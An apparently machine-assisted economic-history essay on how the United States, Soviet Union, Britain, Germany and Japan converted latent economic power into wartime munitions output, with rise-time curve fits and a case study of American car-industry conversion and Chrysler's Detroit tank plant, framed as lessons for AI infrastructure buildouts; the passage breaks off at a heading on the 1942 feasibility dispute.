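# Industrial Mobilization in the Second World War as a Test of Converting Latent Power, with Lessons for AI Buildouts

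## Latent power, fielded power and the balance before the war

Industrial mobilization in the Second World War meant shifting whole national economies from civilian work to making weapons and raising armies. Every major belligerent attempted it, but the United States and the Soviet Union did it on a scale their enemies had not planned for, even though those enemies knew roughly how large the two economies were. Governments and companies now building data centers, chip supply and electricity supply for artificial intelligence (AI) face a related question about how much of a country's potential turns into usable capacity, and how soon.

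In 1941, the size of a country's economy was a poor guide to its output of munitions (weapons and combat equipment of all kinds, including aircraft and warships). The United States had by far the world's largest economy that year. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, puts its gross domestic product (GDP) at $1,094 billion and Germany's at $412 billion, in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. Yet American factories made $4.5 billion worth of munitions and German factories made $6 billion worth, at 1944 American prices. Raymond Goldsmith, formerly of the US War Production Board, published those estimates in 1946, and Harrison (1988) reprints them in *Resource mobilization for World War II*. The American economy was therefore 2.7 times the size of Germany's but produced three quarters as many munitions. By 1943, the United States was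 producing nearly three times as many as Germany. Over those two years, American GDP grew by 28 per cent and American munitions output grew more than eightfold.

### Two kinds of power

In *Wealth and Power*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer (2001) defines latent power as the "socio-economic ingredients that go into building military power", chiefly wealth and population. Military power is the army a state actually has, with its supporting air and naval forces. He also distinguishes wealth in general from "mobilizable wealth", the part a state can spend on forces. A peasant who eats most of what he grows adds to national output but adds almost nothing to mobilizable wealth. For the years from 1816 to 1960, Mearsheimer therefore measures latent power by iron and steel production and energy consumption, weighted equally, rather than by national output.

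Latent power is the wealth, population, industry and technology from which a state could build usable power. Fielded power means forces that are equipped, staffed, in place and usable now, a slightly stricter definition than Mearsheimer's definition of military power. A finished tank in a Michigan rail yard is not yet fielded power in North Africa. In 1941 the United States had 1.6 million people in uniform and Germany had 7.3 million. Conversion is the whole process of turning latent power into fielded power, and industrial conversion is the part that happens in factories.

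Mearsheimer gives three reasons why rich states are not always strong ones, and all three apply here.

States put different shares of their wealth into military force. Between 1840 and 1860 Britain held close to 70 per cent of the wealth of the European great powers but kept a modest army, because a large one would have been hard to use across the Channel. In the 1930s British ministers limited rearmament for fear of wrecking the economy. Differing shares also explain most of the puzzle of 1941, when Germany spent nearly twice as much on its military as the United States from an economy well under half the size. Harrison's lecture slides, *World War II* (2019), put military spending that year at 11 per cent of American GDP and 52 per cent of German GDP. Those shares work out to about $120 billion for the United States and $214 billion for Germany.

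States also differ in how efficiently they turn wealth into weapons. Mearsheimer's example is the Soviet Union, which made 24,446 tanks in 1942 to Germany's 9,200, although by his measure Germany was by then more than three times as wealthy. On Harrison's figures, Germany's GDP was about 1.5 times the Soviet Union's that year, which makes the Soviet result much less extreme, though still remarkable.

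The last reason is that states buy different kinds of force. In 1941 the United States spent 3.7 times as much on munitions as on military pay, while Harrison's ratio for Germany is 0.8. This is probably why the American shortfall in munitions was smaller than the shortfall in total military spending.

### Better measures, and their limits

GDP overstates the power of large, poor countries. Michael Beckley, another political scientist, argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that the usual indicators count gross resources without subtracting what a country must spend to produce its output and to feed, police and protect its own people. The remainder, which he calls net resources, is what matters in a contest. Since few countries keep accounts of those costs, Beckley approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. GDP represents a country's size, and GDP per head represents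 how much it has left after maintaining itself.

The last column below applies his formula to Harrison's figures for 1938. Those figures exclude colonies, and Germany's also excludes Austria.

| Country | Population (millions) | GDP ($ billion, 1990 prices) | GDP per head ($) | GDP × GDP per head (Germany = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 130.5 | 800 | 6,134 | 273 |
| Germany | 68.6 | 351 | 5,126 | 100 |
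| Britain | 47.5 | 284 | 5,983 | 94 |
| France | 42.0 | 186 | 4,424 | 46 |
| Soviet Union | 167.0 | 359 | 2,150 | 43 |
| Italy | 43.4 | 141 | 3,244 | 25 |
| Japan | 71.9 | 169 | 2,356 | 22 |
| China (without Manchuria) | 411.7 | 321 | 778 | 14 |

The product of GDP and GDP per capita equals GDP squared divided by population, so it is best read as a ranking, and a score of 273 does not mean 2.7 times as many tanks as a score of 100.

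The correction helps for most of these countries. China's GDP was almost twice Japan's, but China ranks below Japan in the last column, and its economy did disintegrate after Japan attacked in 1937. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, found broader support. Across twenty country records from the two world wars, pre-war GDP per head explained about three fifths of the variation in how national output changed during the fighting, with richer economies tending to grow and poorer ones to shrink.

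The Soviet Union does not fit Beckley's measure. In 1938 its GDP was slightly larger than Germany's and its score on the measure was less than half of Germany's, yet it went on to make more weapons. Harrison treats it as the exception to his rule, a command economy that could produce military power out of proportion to its economic weight. That is fair as history, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the measure for prediction. A German planner who used Beckley's formula in 1940 would have underestimated the Soviet Union more than one who looked only at GDP, and would have been more confident about invading.

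Both measures leave out the process between resources and forces. A study for the US Army by the research organisation RAND tries to describe it. Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age*, divide national power into three realms. The first is resources, which they too call latent power. The second is national performance: the outside pressure on a country, the capacity of its government to act on its own society, and the ideas that guide both. The third is military capability. Inside that third realm sits what they call "conversion capability", an armed force's ability to make effective units out of the budgets, people, bases and equipment it receives. They trace it to five factors:

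- the threats a country faces and its strategy for meeting them
- relations between soldiers and civilian leaders
- contact with foreign militaries
- doctrine, training and organisation
- the capacity to innovate

Their example of failure is the Iraqi army of 1991, which had fairly modern equipment but too little training to use it. Their concept is narrower than conversion in the full sense because it begins once the military has its resources, so it leaves out most of what happened in American and Soviet factories.

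Tellis and colleagues decline to reduce any of this to a score because, they argue, a formula simple enough to compute would lose the detail an analyst needs. A Carnegie Endowment paper on American power says more bluntly that weighted indices give a false impression of clarity.

### The chain from decision to force

Conversion in the war ran through a chain of steps, and each of them took time.

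Converting latent power into fielded power began with a political decision. Tooze, in *Chartbook Newsletter 25*, traces President Roosevelt's armaments drive to Germany's conquests, and without such a shock the American economy could have stayed on civilian work for years. A government then needed the power to put war orders ahead of civilian ones and to make firms comply. Next, it needed factories and machine tools. When American law allowed Britain to buy arms for cash from November 1939, the United States had too few factories to fill the orders, and Harrison notes that the British dollars went first into investment. The factories needed steel, aluminium, rubber and fuel. Their workers and managers needed experience, since people who build the same product many times learn to build it in fewer hours. Finally, the armed forces had to train crews and find ships to carry them and their equipment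 to the fighting.

These steps overlap, so adding their durations would overstate the total time. They also depend on one another, and a surplus at one step does not make up for a shortage at the next. In March 1942 American army officers warned the Army-Navy Munitions Board, in a passage Harrison quotes, that the country was heading for "guns without gun sights, tanks without guns, planes without bomb sights". They also expected finished aircraft to sit at home for lack of merchant ships.

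The conversion lag is the time between the decision to convert and the arrival of usable power. Its length depends heavily on which start and end points one picks. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, dates the peak of American munitions production to late 1943 and early 1944, when it almost equalled that of all the other belligerents together. The climb to that peak took about three and a half years from the fall of France in June 1940, or about two years from the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which Tassava calls an enormous spur to conversion. Both figures cover production only and leave out the time needed for training and shipping.

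### What the balance of 1938 could and could not show

The Axis powers had fewer people and less output than the Allies before the war began. Harrison compares Britain, France, Poland and Czechoslovakia, together with the British and French empires, with Germany, Austria, Italy, Japan and the Italian and Japanese colonies. In 1938 the first group had 690 million people and a GDP of $1,024 billion, while the second had 259 million people and a GDP of $751 billion. The Allies therefore led by 2.7 to 1 in population and 1.4 to 1 in output. Harrison treats the GDP figures as only indicative because many of the colonial figures rest on indirect evidence.

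The Allies had the larger population and GDP only when the empires and the smaller states are included. Without them, Britain and France had about half the population and 70 per cent of the GDP of Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan combined.

| Allies to Axis, at 1938 values | Population | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1938, all territories | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1938, great powers only | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1942, all territories except China | 1.2 | 1.1 |
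| 1942, great powers only | 1.8 | 2.1 |

By 1942 the Axis had conquered so much that the two sides were nearly equal in total GDP, counting all the territory each held. Among the great powers alone, the entry of the United States and the Soviet Union had given the Allies a lead of 2.1 to 1. The great-power figures are the better guide because poor and distant territories yielded little to whoever held them. Germany got as much food from France as from all the Soviet land it occupied, and Harrison observes that Britain lived on food from the United States and Canada, not India.

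GDP and population limit how many weapons a country can make and how many people it can enlist. When the gap between two sides is wide enough, these limits almost entirely determine which side can produce more. Japan eventually put some 70 per cent of its national income into the war and Italy about 20 per cent, but Harrison argues that the difference hardly mattered because both economies were so much smaller than those of Britain and the United States. The German and Soviet economies were much closer in size, so the share each country mobilized mattered a great deal on the eastern front.

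A pre-war figure is only approximate, though, even as a ceiling. American GDP nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944, partly because the Depression had left much capacity idle. Soviet GDP fell by a third between 1940 and 1942 under the German invasion.

The size of a country's economy in 1938 also did not determine how soon it would reach its ceiling on military output. The United States spent 1 per cent of its GDP on the military in 1939 and 42 per cent in 1943. The Soviet Union raised the military share of its output by 44 percentage points between 1940 and 1942. Japan's share rose by 43 points, on a somewhat different price basis, between 1942 and 1944, when it was already losing. Comparing Soviet with German industry, Harrison (2000) stresses that the timing of weapons output mattered as well as its volume, and that Soviet factories made more of their wartime total early.

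Germany and Japan planned to win before the richer side could bring its resources to bear. Harrison points out that the aggressors in both world wars planned short campaigns for this reason. The strategy worked repeatedly from 1937 to the spring of 1941, and France fell in six weeks with its empire's resources mostly unused. He dates the end of the strategy's success to the Battle of Moscow in late 1941, after which economic weight began to affect the outcome. His later lecture slides put the turning point in the second half of 1942, with Midway, Alamein and Stalingrad. The two dates are compatible if Moscow ended the chance of a quick victory and the battles of 1942 cost the Axis the initiative.

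### Chronology, 1939 to 1943

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1939 | Germany invades Poland. Britain and France declare war on Germany. |
| November 1939 | The US Congress lifts its arms embargo. Countries at war may buy American weapons if they pay cash and carry them in their own ships. |
| May–June 1940 | Germany conquers the Netherlands, Belgium and France. The United States begins large-scale rearmament. |
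| March 1941 | The Lend-Lease Act lets the United States supply its future allies with weapons, materials and food without payment in cash. |
| June 1941 | Germany invades the Soviet Union and within months overruns much of its western industry. |
| December 1941 | The Red Army counter-attacks outside Moscow. Japan attacks Pearl Harbor, and Germany declares war on the United States. |
| June 1942 | The US Navy sinks four Japanese aircraft carriers at Midway. |
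| July–November 1942 | British forces halt and then defeat the German and Italian army at Alamein in Egypt. |
| August 1942–February 1943 | The Red Army holds Stalingrad, then surrounds and destroys a German army there. |
| July 1943 | Germany's last large offensive in the east fails at Kursk. American and British forces land in Sicily. |
| September 1943 | Italy surrenders. |
| Late 1943 | American munitions production reaches its peak. |

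## How quickly war production rose in each country

Goldsmith's munitions estimates are still the usual starting point for dating when each country reached the limit of its output, which pre-war GDP does not show. They value every country's munitions in 1944 American prices, which removes the effect of differing national prices and wages. The table gives his figures in billions of dollars, with each year's output as a percentage of that country's peak in brackets.

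| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 (4) | 4.5 (11) | 20 (48) | 38 (90) | 42 (100) |
| Soviet Union | 5 (31) | 8.5 (53) | 11.5 (72) | 14 (88) | 16 (100) |
| Britain | 3.5 (32) | 6.5 (59) | 9 (82) | 11 (100) | 11 (100) |
| Germany | 6 (35) | 6 (35) | 8.5 (50) | 13.5 (79) | 17 (100) |
| Japan | 1 (17) | 2 (33) | 3 (50) | 4.5 (75) | 6 (100) |

Germany had a long head start. From 1935 to 1939 it made an average of $2.4 billion of munitions a year, as much as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union combined. It was still the largest producer in 1940, but its output did not grow in 1941. The United States produced 4 per cent of its eventual peak output in 1940 and 11 per cent in 1941, when most of its industry was still doing civilian work. It reached 48 per cent in 1942 and 90 per cent in 1943. The $18 billion increase from 1942 to 1943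 was larger than Germany's entire output in its best year.

### Spending and output moved at different speeds

Lend-Lease makes it hard to tell how much of these differences came from how hard each government tried. The usual measure of effort is the share of national income that went to the war, but American goods sent to Britain or the Soviet Union counted both as American federal spending and as part of the recipient's war budget.

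Harrison dealt with this in his 1988 comparison by using two measures. The first counts the resources a country used in its own war effort, wherever they came from. For the United States, this is military spending minus net exports. The second counts the resources a country financed at home, whoever used them. For Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany, this is military spending minus net imports. He divides both by net national product, which is national output after an allowance for worn-out capital. Net national product is smaller than GDP, so these percentages are higher than shares of GDP would be.

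| Per cent of net national product | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, used | 1 | 1 | 13 | 36 | 47 | 47 |
| United States, financed at home | 2 | 3 | 14 | 40 | 53 | 54 |
| Britain, used | 16 | 48 | 55 | 54 | 57 | 56 |
| Britain, financed at home | 8 | 31 | 41 | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| Soviet Union, used | – | 20 | – | 75 | 76 | 69 |
| Soviet Union, financed at home | – | 20 | – | 66 | 58 | 52 |
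| Germany, used | 25 | 44 | 56 | 69 | 76 | – |
| Germany, financed at home | 24 | 36 | 44 | 52 | 60 | – |

Whether Britain or the United States ranks higher depends on the measure. At their peaks, Britain used 57 per cent of its income on the war and the United States 47 per cent. But counting only what each country financed from its own output, the United States ranks higher, at 54 per cent against 47 per cent. Germany's two figures for 1943 differ by 16 points because it was drawing heavily on occupied countries.

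Neither measure is a good guide to how fast weapons production rose. Between 1940 and 1941, the share of income that Germany spent on the war rose by 12 percentage points, but on Goldsmith's figures its munitions output did not rise, partly because the money went into a larger army and partly because output per worker in its munitions plants fell. In Harrison's later estimates, Germany shifted 29 per cent of national income to the war between 1939 and 1941. The largest two-year shift in the United States, from 1941 to 1943, was similar, at 31 or 32 per cent, but the results were very different.

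A share can also rise because income is falling. The same later estimates, which draw on Soviet archives, put the Soviet military burden at 17 per cent of national product in 1940 and 61 per cent in 1942, lower than the figures in the table. The share grew 3.6-fold, but real military spending grew only about 2.4-fold because Soviet GDP shrank by about a third.

### Fitting a curve to the climb

Growth rates are not much better as a measure of speed. A country that begins the war almost unarmed will show enormous growth from a tiny base. Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, makes this objection and fits a logistic curve instead. This is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, steepens, and then levels off as it nears a ceiling:

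y = k / (1 + e^(a + bt))

- y is war production, as a fraction of the wartime peak.
- t is time in years, counted from the month or quarter of the peak, so every earlier date is negative.
- k is the ceiling that the curve approaches. A value of 1.08 means a ceiling 8 per cent above the highest output the country actually reached.
- e is the constant 2.718, the base of natural logarithms.
- a slides the curve earlier or later relative to the peak.
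- b sets the steepness. It is negative for a rising curve, and the further it is from zero, the faster the climb.

The rise time is how long the curve takes to go from 10 per cent to 90 per cent of its ceiling, and it depends only on b. When y is 10 per cent of k, the bottom of the fraction must equal 10, so e^(a + bt) equals 9. When y is 90 per cent of k, e^(a + bt) equals 1/9. Taking natural logarithms, a + bt has to fall from 2.197 to −2.197, which is a drop of 4.39. It drops by |b| each year, so:

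rise time = 4.39 / |b|

Dividing 4.39 by the absolute value of b gives 2.4 years for the United States (b = −1.797), 3.3 years for the Soviet Union (b = −1.315) and 4.4 years for Britain (b = −1.008).

The same equation gives the half-way date. Output is half of the ceiling when e^(a + bt) = 1, which means a + bt = 0 and t = −a/b. For the United States, t = −2.310 / 1.797 = −1.29, so the half-way date is 1.29 years before the December 1943 peak, in September 1942.

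| | Peak (t = 0) | k | a | b | Rise time (years) | Half-way date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 1943 | 1.076 | −2.310 | −1.797 | 2.4 | September 1942 |
| Britain, First World War | 1918 | 1.066 | −2.891 | −1.559 | 2.8 | second half of 1916 |
| Soviet Union | third quarter of 1944 | 1.032 | −3.656 | −1.315 | 3.3 | late 1941 |
| Britain, Second World War | first quarter of 1944 | 1.077 | −2.553 | −1.008 | 4.4 | mid-1941 |

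For the United States, the fitted curve agrees well with Goldsmith's figures, although Harrison used a different series, from the government's *Survey of Current Business*. The curve gives 12 per cent of the peak in mid-1941 and 45 per cent in mid-1942, while Goldsmith's annual figures are 11 and 48 per cent.

In the Second World War, Britain was the first of the three Allies to reach the halfway point in war production, followed by the Soviet Union and then, about ten months later, the United States. The speed of the increase followed the opposite order, with American output rising fastest and British output slowest. For an enemy planning a short war, when each country reached the halfway point probably mattered more than how fast its output rose.

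The American curve passes 10 per cent of its ceiling in June 1941 and 90 per cent in November 1943. The rise time between those points therefore excludes the first year of rearmament, which followed the fall of France in June 1940. Counting from the fall of France, the United States took about two and a quarter years to reach half its production ceiling and nearly three and a half to reach 90 per cent.

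These rise times are less precise than they look. Harrison says the differences among the four curves in the table are not great. He marks which parameters are statistically significant but gives no margins of error, and some of the early data are sparse. The American series has only half-yearly figures before 1942, and he enters each six times to match the monthly figures that follow. The curve for the First World War rests on five annual observations. The gap between 2.4 and 4.4 years is probably real, but the gap between 2.4 and 2.8 is too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

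### Why Germany does not fit

German output never reached the plateau that a logistic curve requires. It stagnated in 1941, climbed until July 1944 and then fell. Without a plateau, the data give little basis for estimating the ceiling, k, and the fitted value is an absurd 569 times Germany's actual peak output. The fitted half-way date is early 1963. Neither k nor a is statistically significant.

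The German value of b, −0.344, is significant and can be read as a growth rate, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling is almost the same as steady exponential growth. The rate is about 41 per cent a year, which means doubling every two years. The series therefore looks like a long, gradual climb with no surge. Harrison concludes that Germany's industrial mobilization was a comparative failure because it approached its peak too gradually. He also doubts the "production miracle" usually credited to Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in 1942. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate under Speer looks much like a return to the trend of late 1939 to late 1940.

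Hitler demanded a steep increase in munitions output between 1939 and 1941 and committed major resources to it, but the increase did not happen. Harrison therefore follows the historian Richard Overy in rejecting an older explanation that Hitler kept output low on purpose because he expected quick victories that would not need many munitions.

### Later estimates for the Soviet Union

Goldsmith's Soviet figures are the weakest part of his table. They rank the Soviet Union as the world's largest munitions producer in 1941, with output already at 53 per cent of its peak. Harrison (1989), in *The volume of Soviet munitions output, 1937-1944*, rebuilt the series from published counts of aircraft, tanks, guns and shells, and from naval spending. His estimate for 1941 is 38 per cent of the peak. The two estimates for 1942 are almost identical, at 72 and 73 per cent, so Harrison's series shows a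 much steeper rise that year.

Much of the confusion about Soviet growth comes from prices. The official Soviet index, published in 1965, showed output rising 2.5 times between 1940 and 1944, while Goldsmith's figures imply 3.2 times. Harrison found that the official index tracked spending at current prices, which hid a large part of the growth because Soviet weapons were getting much cheaper. A T-34 tank cost 269,500 roubles in 1941 and 135,000 in 1943. When he held prices fixed, output rose 4.35 times at 1941 prices or 4.0 times at 1944 prices, so the choice of year matters little. None of these indices allows for improvements in the weapons, so Harrison treats his own as a lower bound.

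Harrison's *Soviet Munitions Output* says that nearly all the data underlying the earlier estimates were state secrets before the archives opened, and that his 1996 book has more reliable estimates. A logistic curve fitted to the series in that book puts Soviet munitions output in mid-1941 at about 40 per cent of its peak. Archival counts show that Soviet factories made 23 per cent as many tanks and 37 per cent as many combat aircraft in 1941 as in 1944. Goldsmith's figure of $8.5 billion for 1941 is therefore almost certainly too high. At 38 per cent of his $16 billion figure for 1944, it would be about $6.1 billion.

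The revision also softens the contrast between the United States and Germany. To compare levels, Harrison took Goldsmith's estimates for 1944, which he calls very rough, and worked backwards using a separate production index for each country. On that basis, all four countries were producing at about the same rate in 1941. Measured against American war output in 1944, the United States stood at 15 per cent and Germany at 14 per cent. Goldsmith puts American output in 1941 a quarter below Germany's. Even on Harrison's figures, the United States was producing far less than its much larger economy could.

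### What the curves leave out

Each rise time depends on Harrison's data, which begin at different stages of rearmament in different countries. The British series starts in the last quarter of 1939, but the fitted curve passes 10 per cent of its ceiling several months earlier, so the start of the British rise is extrapolated. The problem is larger for the Soviet Union. Harrison's 1989 index, which is less reliable for the years before 1940, puts Soviet output at 10 per cent of its peak in 1937 and 91 per cent in 1943. By that measure, the rise took about six years, not 3.3. But the wartime part of the rise was faster than the fitted curve suggests. Harrison reports that Soviet output was within 5 per cent of its peak by the last quarter of 1942, when the curve is still at 82 per cent.

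The figure of 3.3 years summarizes the Soviet buildup poorly, because the Soviet Union spent the late 1930s building a large arms industry and then roughly doubled its output in a single year under invasion. The American figure is easier to interpret, because the United States started from almost nothing and the data cover nearly the whole increase.

A smooth curve also does not show interruptions. The Soviet curve passes its halfway point in about November 1941, but in December reported aircraft output was down to two fifths of the ministry's targets.

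Production also differs from fielded power. In 1942 American factories made more than twice as many munitions as German factories, but the United States had 4.0 million people in uniform and Germany had 8.4 million. Harrison calculates that this was $5,400 worth of new munitions for each American in uniform and $900 for each German. Much of the American equipment did not yet have trained soldiers to use it.

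Goldsmith believed that munitions totals explained the outcome of the war about as well as any longer account could. Overy objected that this leaves out moral, political, technical and organizational factors. In *Economics of the World Wars*, Broadberry and Harrison (2008) defend much of Goldsmith's view. They argue that both sides had become able to solve problems of leadership and morale, since armies of millions held together for years despite terrible losses. In their view, this left numbers and supplies to decide the result, though the Axis first had a chance to win by other means.

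Goldsmith's division of munitions output between the fronts shows how much the distribution of weapons could differ from the distribution of fighting. Germany made over $50 billion worth of weapons for the eastern front, where the Soviet side had about $60 billion worth, including imports. In the west, the Allies had well over $100 billion worth, and Germany and Italy had about $40 billion worth. Yet from June 1941 to January 1944, Soviet forces always faced at least 90 per cent of Germany's front-line ground troops.

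## How the United States turned civilian industry to war production

The United States had planned for industrial mobilization for twenty years before it began rearming in 1940, but most of that planning went unused. In the First World War, American troops had fought largely with French and British weapons because American industry converted too late. Congress responded with the National Defense Act of 1920, which made an Assistant Secretary of War responsible for planning the next mobilization. His office founded the Army Industrial College in 1924 and worked with a joint Army and Navy Munitions Board on a series of Industrial Mobilization Plans, the last in 1939.

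In *Industrial Mobilization*, Gropman finds the plans thin and rigid. The main text of the 1939 version ran to 18 pages. Every version depended on "M-Day", the day the country would both declare war and begin to mobilize, because the planners could not imagine an American government starting earlier. They expected a war on one front and gave little thought to arming allies. They also wanted an administrator with sweeping powers over prices, wages and materials. In August 1939 President Roosevelt appointed a War Resources Board, mostly businessmen, to review the plan, and he dissolved the board three months later. Labour unions and farm groups had no seat on it and disliked the plan, and Roosevelt doubted that Congress would pass the laws the plan required.

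The staff work behind the plans proved more useful. By 1940 the planners had surveyed 30,000 firms, and over 90 per cent of the ordnance contracts the Army later negotiated went to firms in those surveys. The War Department also placed educational orders, small contracts that paid firms with no experience of weapons to make a trial batch and work out the tools and methods for making more. Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, counts such orders among the preparations that shortened the later expansion. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Gearing Up Victory* traces the American economic victory back to 1920, which probably gives the early planning too much credit. Hacker also reports that planners and industrial leaders expected mobilization to take 18 months, but it took several years. The Army knew from the surveys which firms to ask for shells or tanks, but those firms still needed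 buildings, tools and orders.

### Orders before factories

Britain and France placed the first large orders. Gropman credits their purchases with laying the foundation for the growth of the American aircraft industry.

The fall of France in June 1940 led Congress to give the Army over $8 billion for the year beginning that July, more than the Army had received in the previous twenty years combined. Roosevelt had already called for 50,000 aircraft a year, but nobody told the officials responsible what kinds he wanted or how many of each.

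Firms were slow to build the plants these orders needed. Many that had expanded for the First World War were left with idle capacity when it ended, and a new weapons factory might have no customer once the emergency passed. Their civilian sales were also finally recovering after a decade of depression. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* quotes Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, who concluded that a capitalist country preparing for war had to "let business make money out of the process".

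The government therefore took over much of the risk. A law of 25 June 1940 allowed the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender created during the Depression, to pay for plant construction and equipment. A tax change let firms write off the cost of a new defence plant over five years, much faster than usual. Munitions output more than tripled between January and December 1941, but from a very low level. Five million Americans were still out of work at the end of the year.

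### Agencies without authority

Between 1940 and 1943 Roosevelt created one coordinating agency after another. Most of them could not settle a dispute without going back to him.

| Start | Agency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| May 1940 | National Defense Advisory Commission | Seven advisers, with no chairman and no power to compel anyone |
| January 1941 | Office of Production Management | Two heads, one from General Motors and one from the unions, and no firm control over civilian production |
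| April 1941 | Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply | Claimed the power to cut civilian output, which the Office of Production Management also claimed |
| August 1941 | Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | Departments kept appealing against its decisions |
| January 1942 | War Production Board | Broad powers on paper, but the Army and Navy kept control of their own contracts |
| May 1943 | Office of War Mobilization | Strong enough to settle disputes, but production was already near its peak |

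Roosevelt had political reasons for this. The historian Robert Cuff, whom *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* cites, argues that the president could not risk a plan that organized labour, farmers and his own New Deal supporters opposed. He also needed industrialists' cooperation, so he could not simply order them about. But the arrangement caused confusion. Businessmen and officers who wanted a decision from the Office of Production Management went from one division to another, sometimes for weeks.

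The War Production Board was supposed to end this. Its chairman, Donald Nelson, had been chief merchandising executive at the retailer Sears, and he could compel any producer to accept a war order. But in the spring of 1942 he let the Army and Navy keep placing contracts without his prior approval. A Senate committee under Harry Truman later blamed many of his difficulties on that decision. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, doubt he had much choice, because the new board had no staff capable of judging so many contracts.

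Thomas Blaisdell, a member of the board's own Planning Committee, was harsher. In a September 1942 memorandum, he wrote of both the board and the armed services, "We have wanted to prevent someone else from controlling." The memorandum appears in the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946).

### Seven months of argument over cars

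The car industry is the clearest example of weak authority delaying conversion. It directly employed more than 500,000 people and used 80 per cent of the country's rubber, 75 per cent of its plate glass, 51 per cent of its malleable iron and 13 per cent of its copper. Every month of ordinary car production therefore used up materials that arms factories needed.

In the spring of 1941 William Knudsen, the former president of General Motors who led the Office of Production Management, negotiated a one-fifth cut in car output that would apply only to the model year beginning in August. In July Leon Henderson, who ran the rival price and civilian supply office, ordered a deeper cut on his own authority. Knudsen's office objected, and Roosevelt had to mediate. In August Roosevelt transferred responsibility for civilian supply from Henderson to the Office of Production Management. The settlement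 that followed would have reduced output by about 43 per cent over the model year, but by only 6.5 per cent in the first four months. American factories built nearly 3.8 million cars in 1941.

On the day of the Pearl Harbor attack, Nelson and his colleagues agreed that converting the car industry completely was their most urgent task. Early in 1942 the War Production Board stopped civilian car production, and the last car left the line on 10 February. Three days later Nelson told trade-journal editors why industry had to convert, according to the transcript in the War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942). By July about 95 per cent of the car industry was on defence work. It later made about a fifth of all American munitions by value, including 56 per cent of the aircraft engines.

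About seven months passed between Henderson's order and the last car. This probably delayed munitions output by less than seven months, because a car plant that closed in July 1941 would still have needed new tools and a firm order for a settled design. Continued car production also wasted rubber and metal, which is harder to excuse.

### Why conversion often meant construction

Some factories did convert their existing plants to make war products. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, by Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, mentions a refrigerator manufacturer that made machine guns and a burial vault maker that switched to 100-pound bombs. Gropman's favourite example is International Silver, a tableware firm that by the end of the war was making surgical instruments, automatic rifles and three million gasoline bombs a month.

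Larger weapons usually needed new buildings. Floor space for aircraft production grew from 13 million square feet before the war to more than 167 million in 1943. The number of engine and propeller plants rose from 41 in 1940 to 81 in 1943, and most of the new plants were much bigger than the old ones. Car companies contributed managers, engineers, suppliers and workers to these sites, who were often more valuable than the companies' old assembly lines.

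The government paid for much of the factory construction through the Defense Plant Corporation, which the Reconstruction Finance Corporation set up in August 1940. Once the Army or Navy certified that it needed a plant, the corporation paid for the land, building and machinery, and kept ownership of them. A private firm leased the plant, often for a nominal rent, ran it, and sold the output to the armed forces. The lease commonly gave the firm an option to buy the plant later. As the owner, the government bore the risk that the war would end early and leave the factory empty.

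Public money paid for about two thirds of the new manufacturing plant built in the war years. An essay from the Independent Institute calls this a fairly comprehensive "socialisation of investment", using John Maynard Keynes's phrase, and criticizes historians for giving it much less attention than wartime taxes.

Hacker finds that most of the new munitions plants were already running when the United States entered the war. This helps explain why output jumped so soon afterwards. The production index for explosives and ammunition (1939 = 100) rose from 424 in 1941 to 2,167 in 1942.

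A shortage of machine tools delayed many of the other plants. These tools are the lathes, milling machines and similar equipment that cut metal into precise parts, and a factory cannot make engines or guns without them. When Merrill Meigs surveyed aircraft makers for the Office of Production Management in 1941, he found no shortage more serious than that of machine tools. The toolmakers had to expand their own factories to raise annual shipments from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942. Early in 1942 the Planning Committee advised the procurement agencies to use simple tools that contractors already owned, even at higher cost, rather than wait for elaborate automatic ones.

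Materials output could not grow as fast as weapons output. Steel output doubled between 1939 and 1943 and aluminium output rose 5.6-fold, while shipbuilding rose 18-fold. Metal diverted from civilian goods made up part of the difference, and the rest led to shortages.

### The tank plant in Detroit

These delays combined in tank production. The United States built only 35 tanks between 1918 and 1933, no two of the same model, so it had almost no tank industry in 1940. That June, Knudsen asked Chrysler to build tanks. The company's engineers had to study the Army's drawings before they could estimate what a tank would cost.

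In August 1940 Chrysler agreed to build 1,000 medium tanks in a new government-owned plant outside Detroit. Within two weeks the Army changed the design, because the fighting in France had shown that the existing M2A1's 37-millimetre gun was too small. The Army wanted a 75-millimetre gun, but no American turret could yet carry one, so the replacement, the M3, had its main gun in the side of the hull, where it could not turn through a full circle. The Army accepted this as a stopgap while its designers worked on the M4 Sherman, which carried the gun in a turret.

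| Year | Tanks built in the United States | At the Detroit plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 331 | Contract in August, construction from September |
| 1941 | 4,052 | First M3 in April |
| 1942 | 24,997 | Switch from the M3 to the M4 in the summer |
| 1943 | 29,497 | M4 production continues in the peak year |
| 1944 | 17,565 | Output falls as the Army needs fewer tanks |

Gropman gives 3,309 tanks for 1940, which looks like a misprint since it is ten times the Army's own count.

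Chrysler took about eight months to go from contract to first tank, even though the site had no building at the start and the design changed significantly early on. National output took longer to grow because other firms were going through the same stages. It averaged about 340 tanks a month in 1941 and 2,080 in 1942. Locomotive builders also took tank orders, though the economic historian Harold Vatter thought the country needed the locomotives more.

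Even this growth fell far short of Roosevelt's demands. In January 1942 he had called for 45,000 tanks that year and 75,000 in 1943.

### The feasibility dispute of 1942

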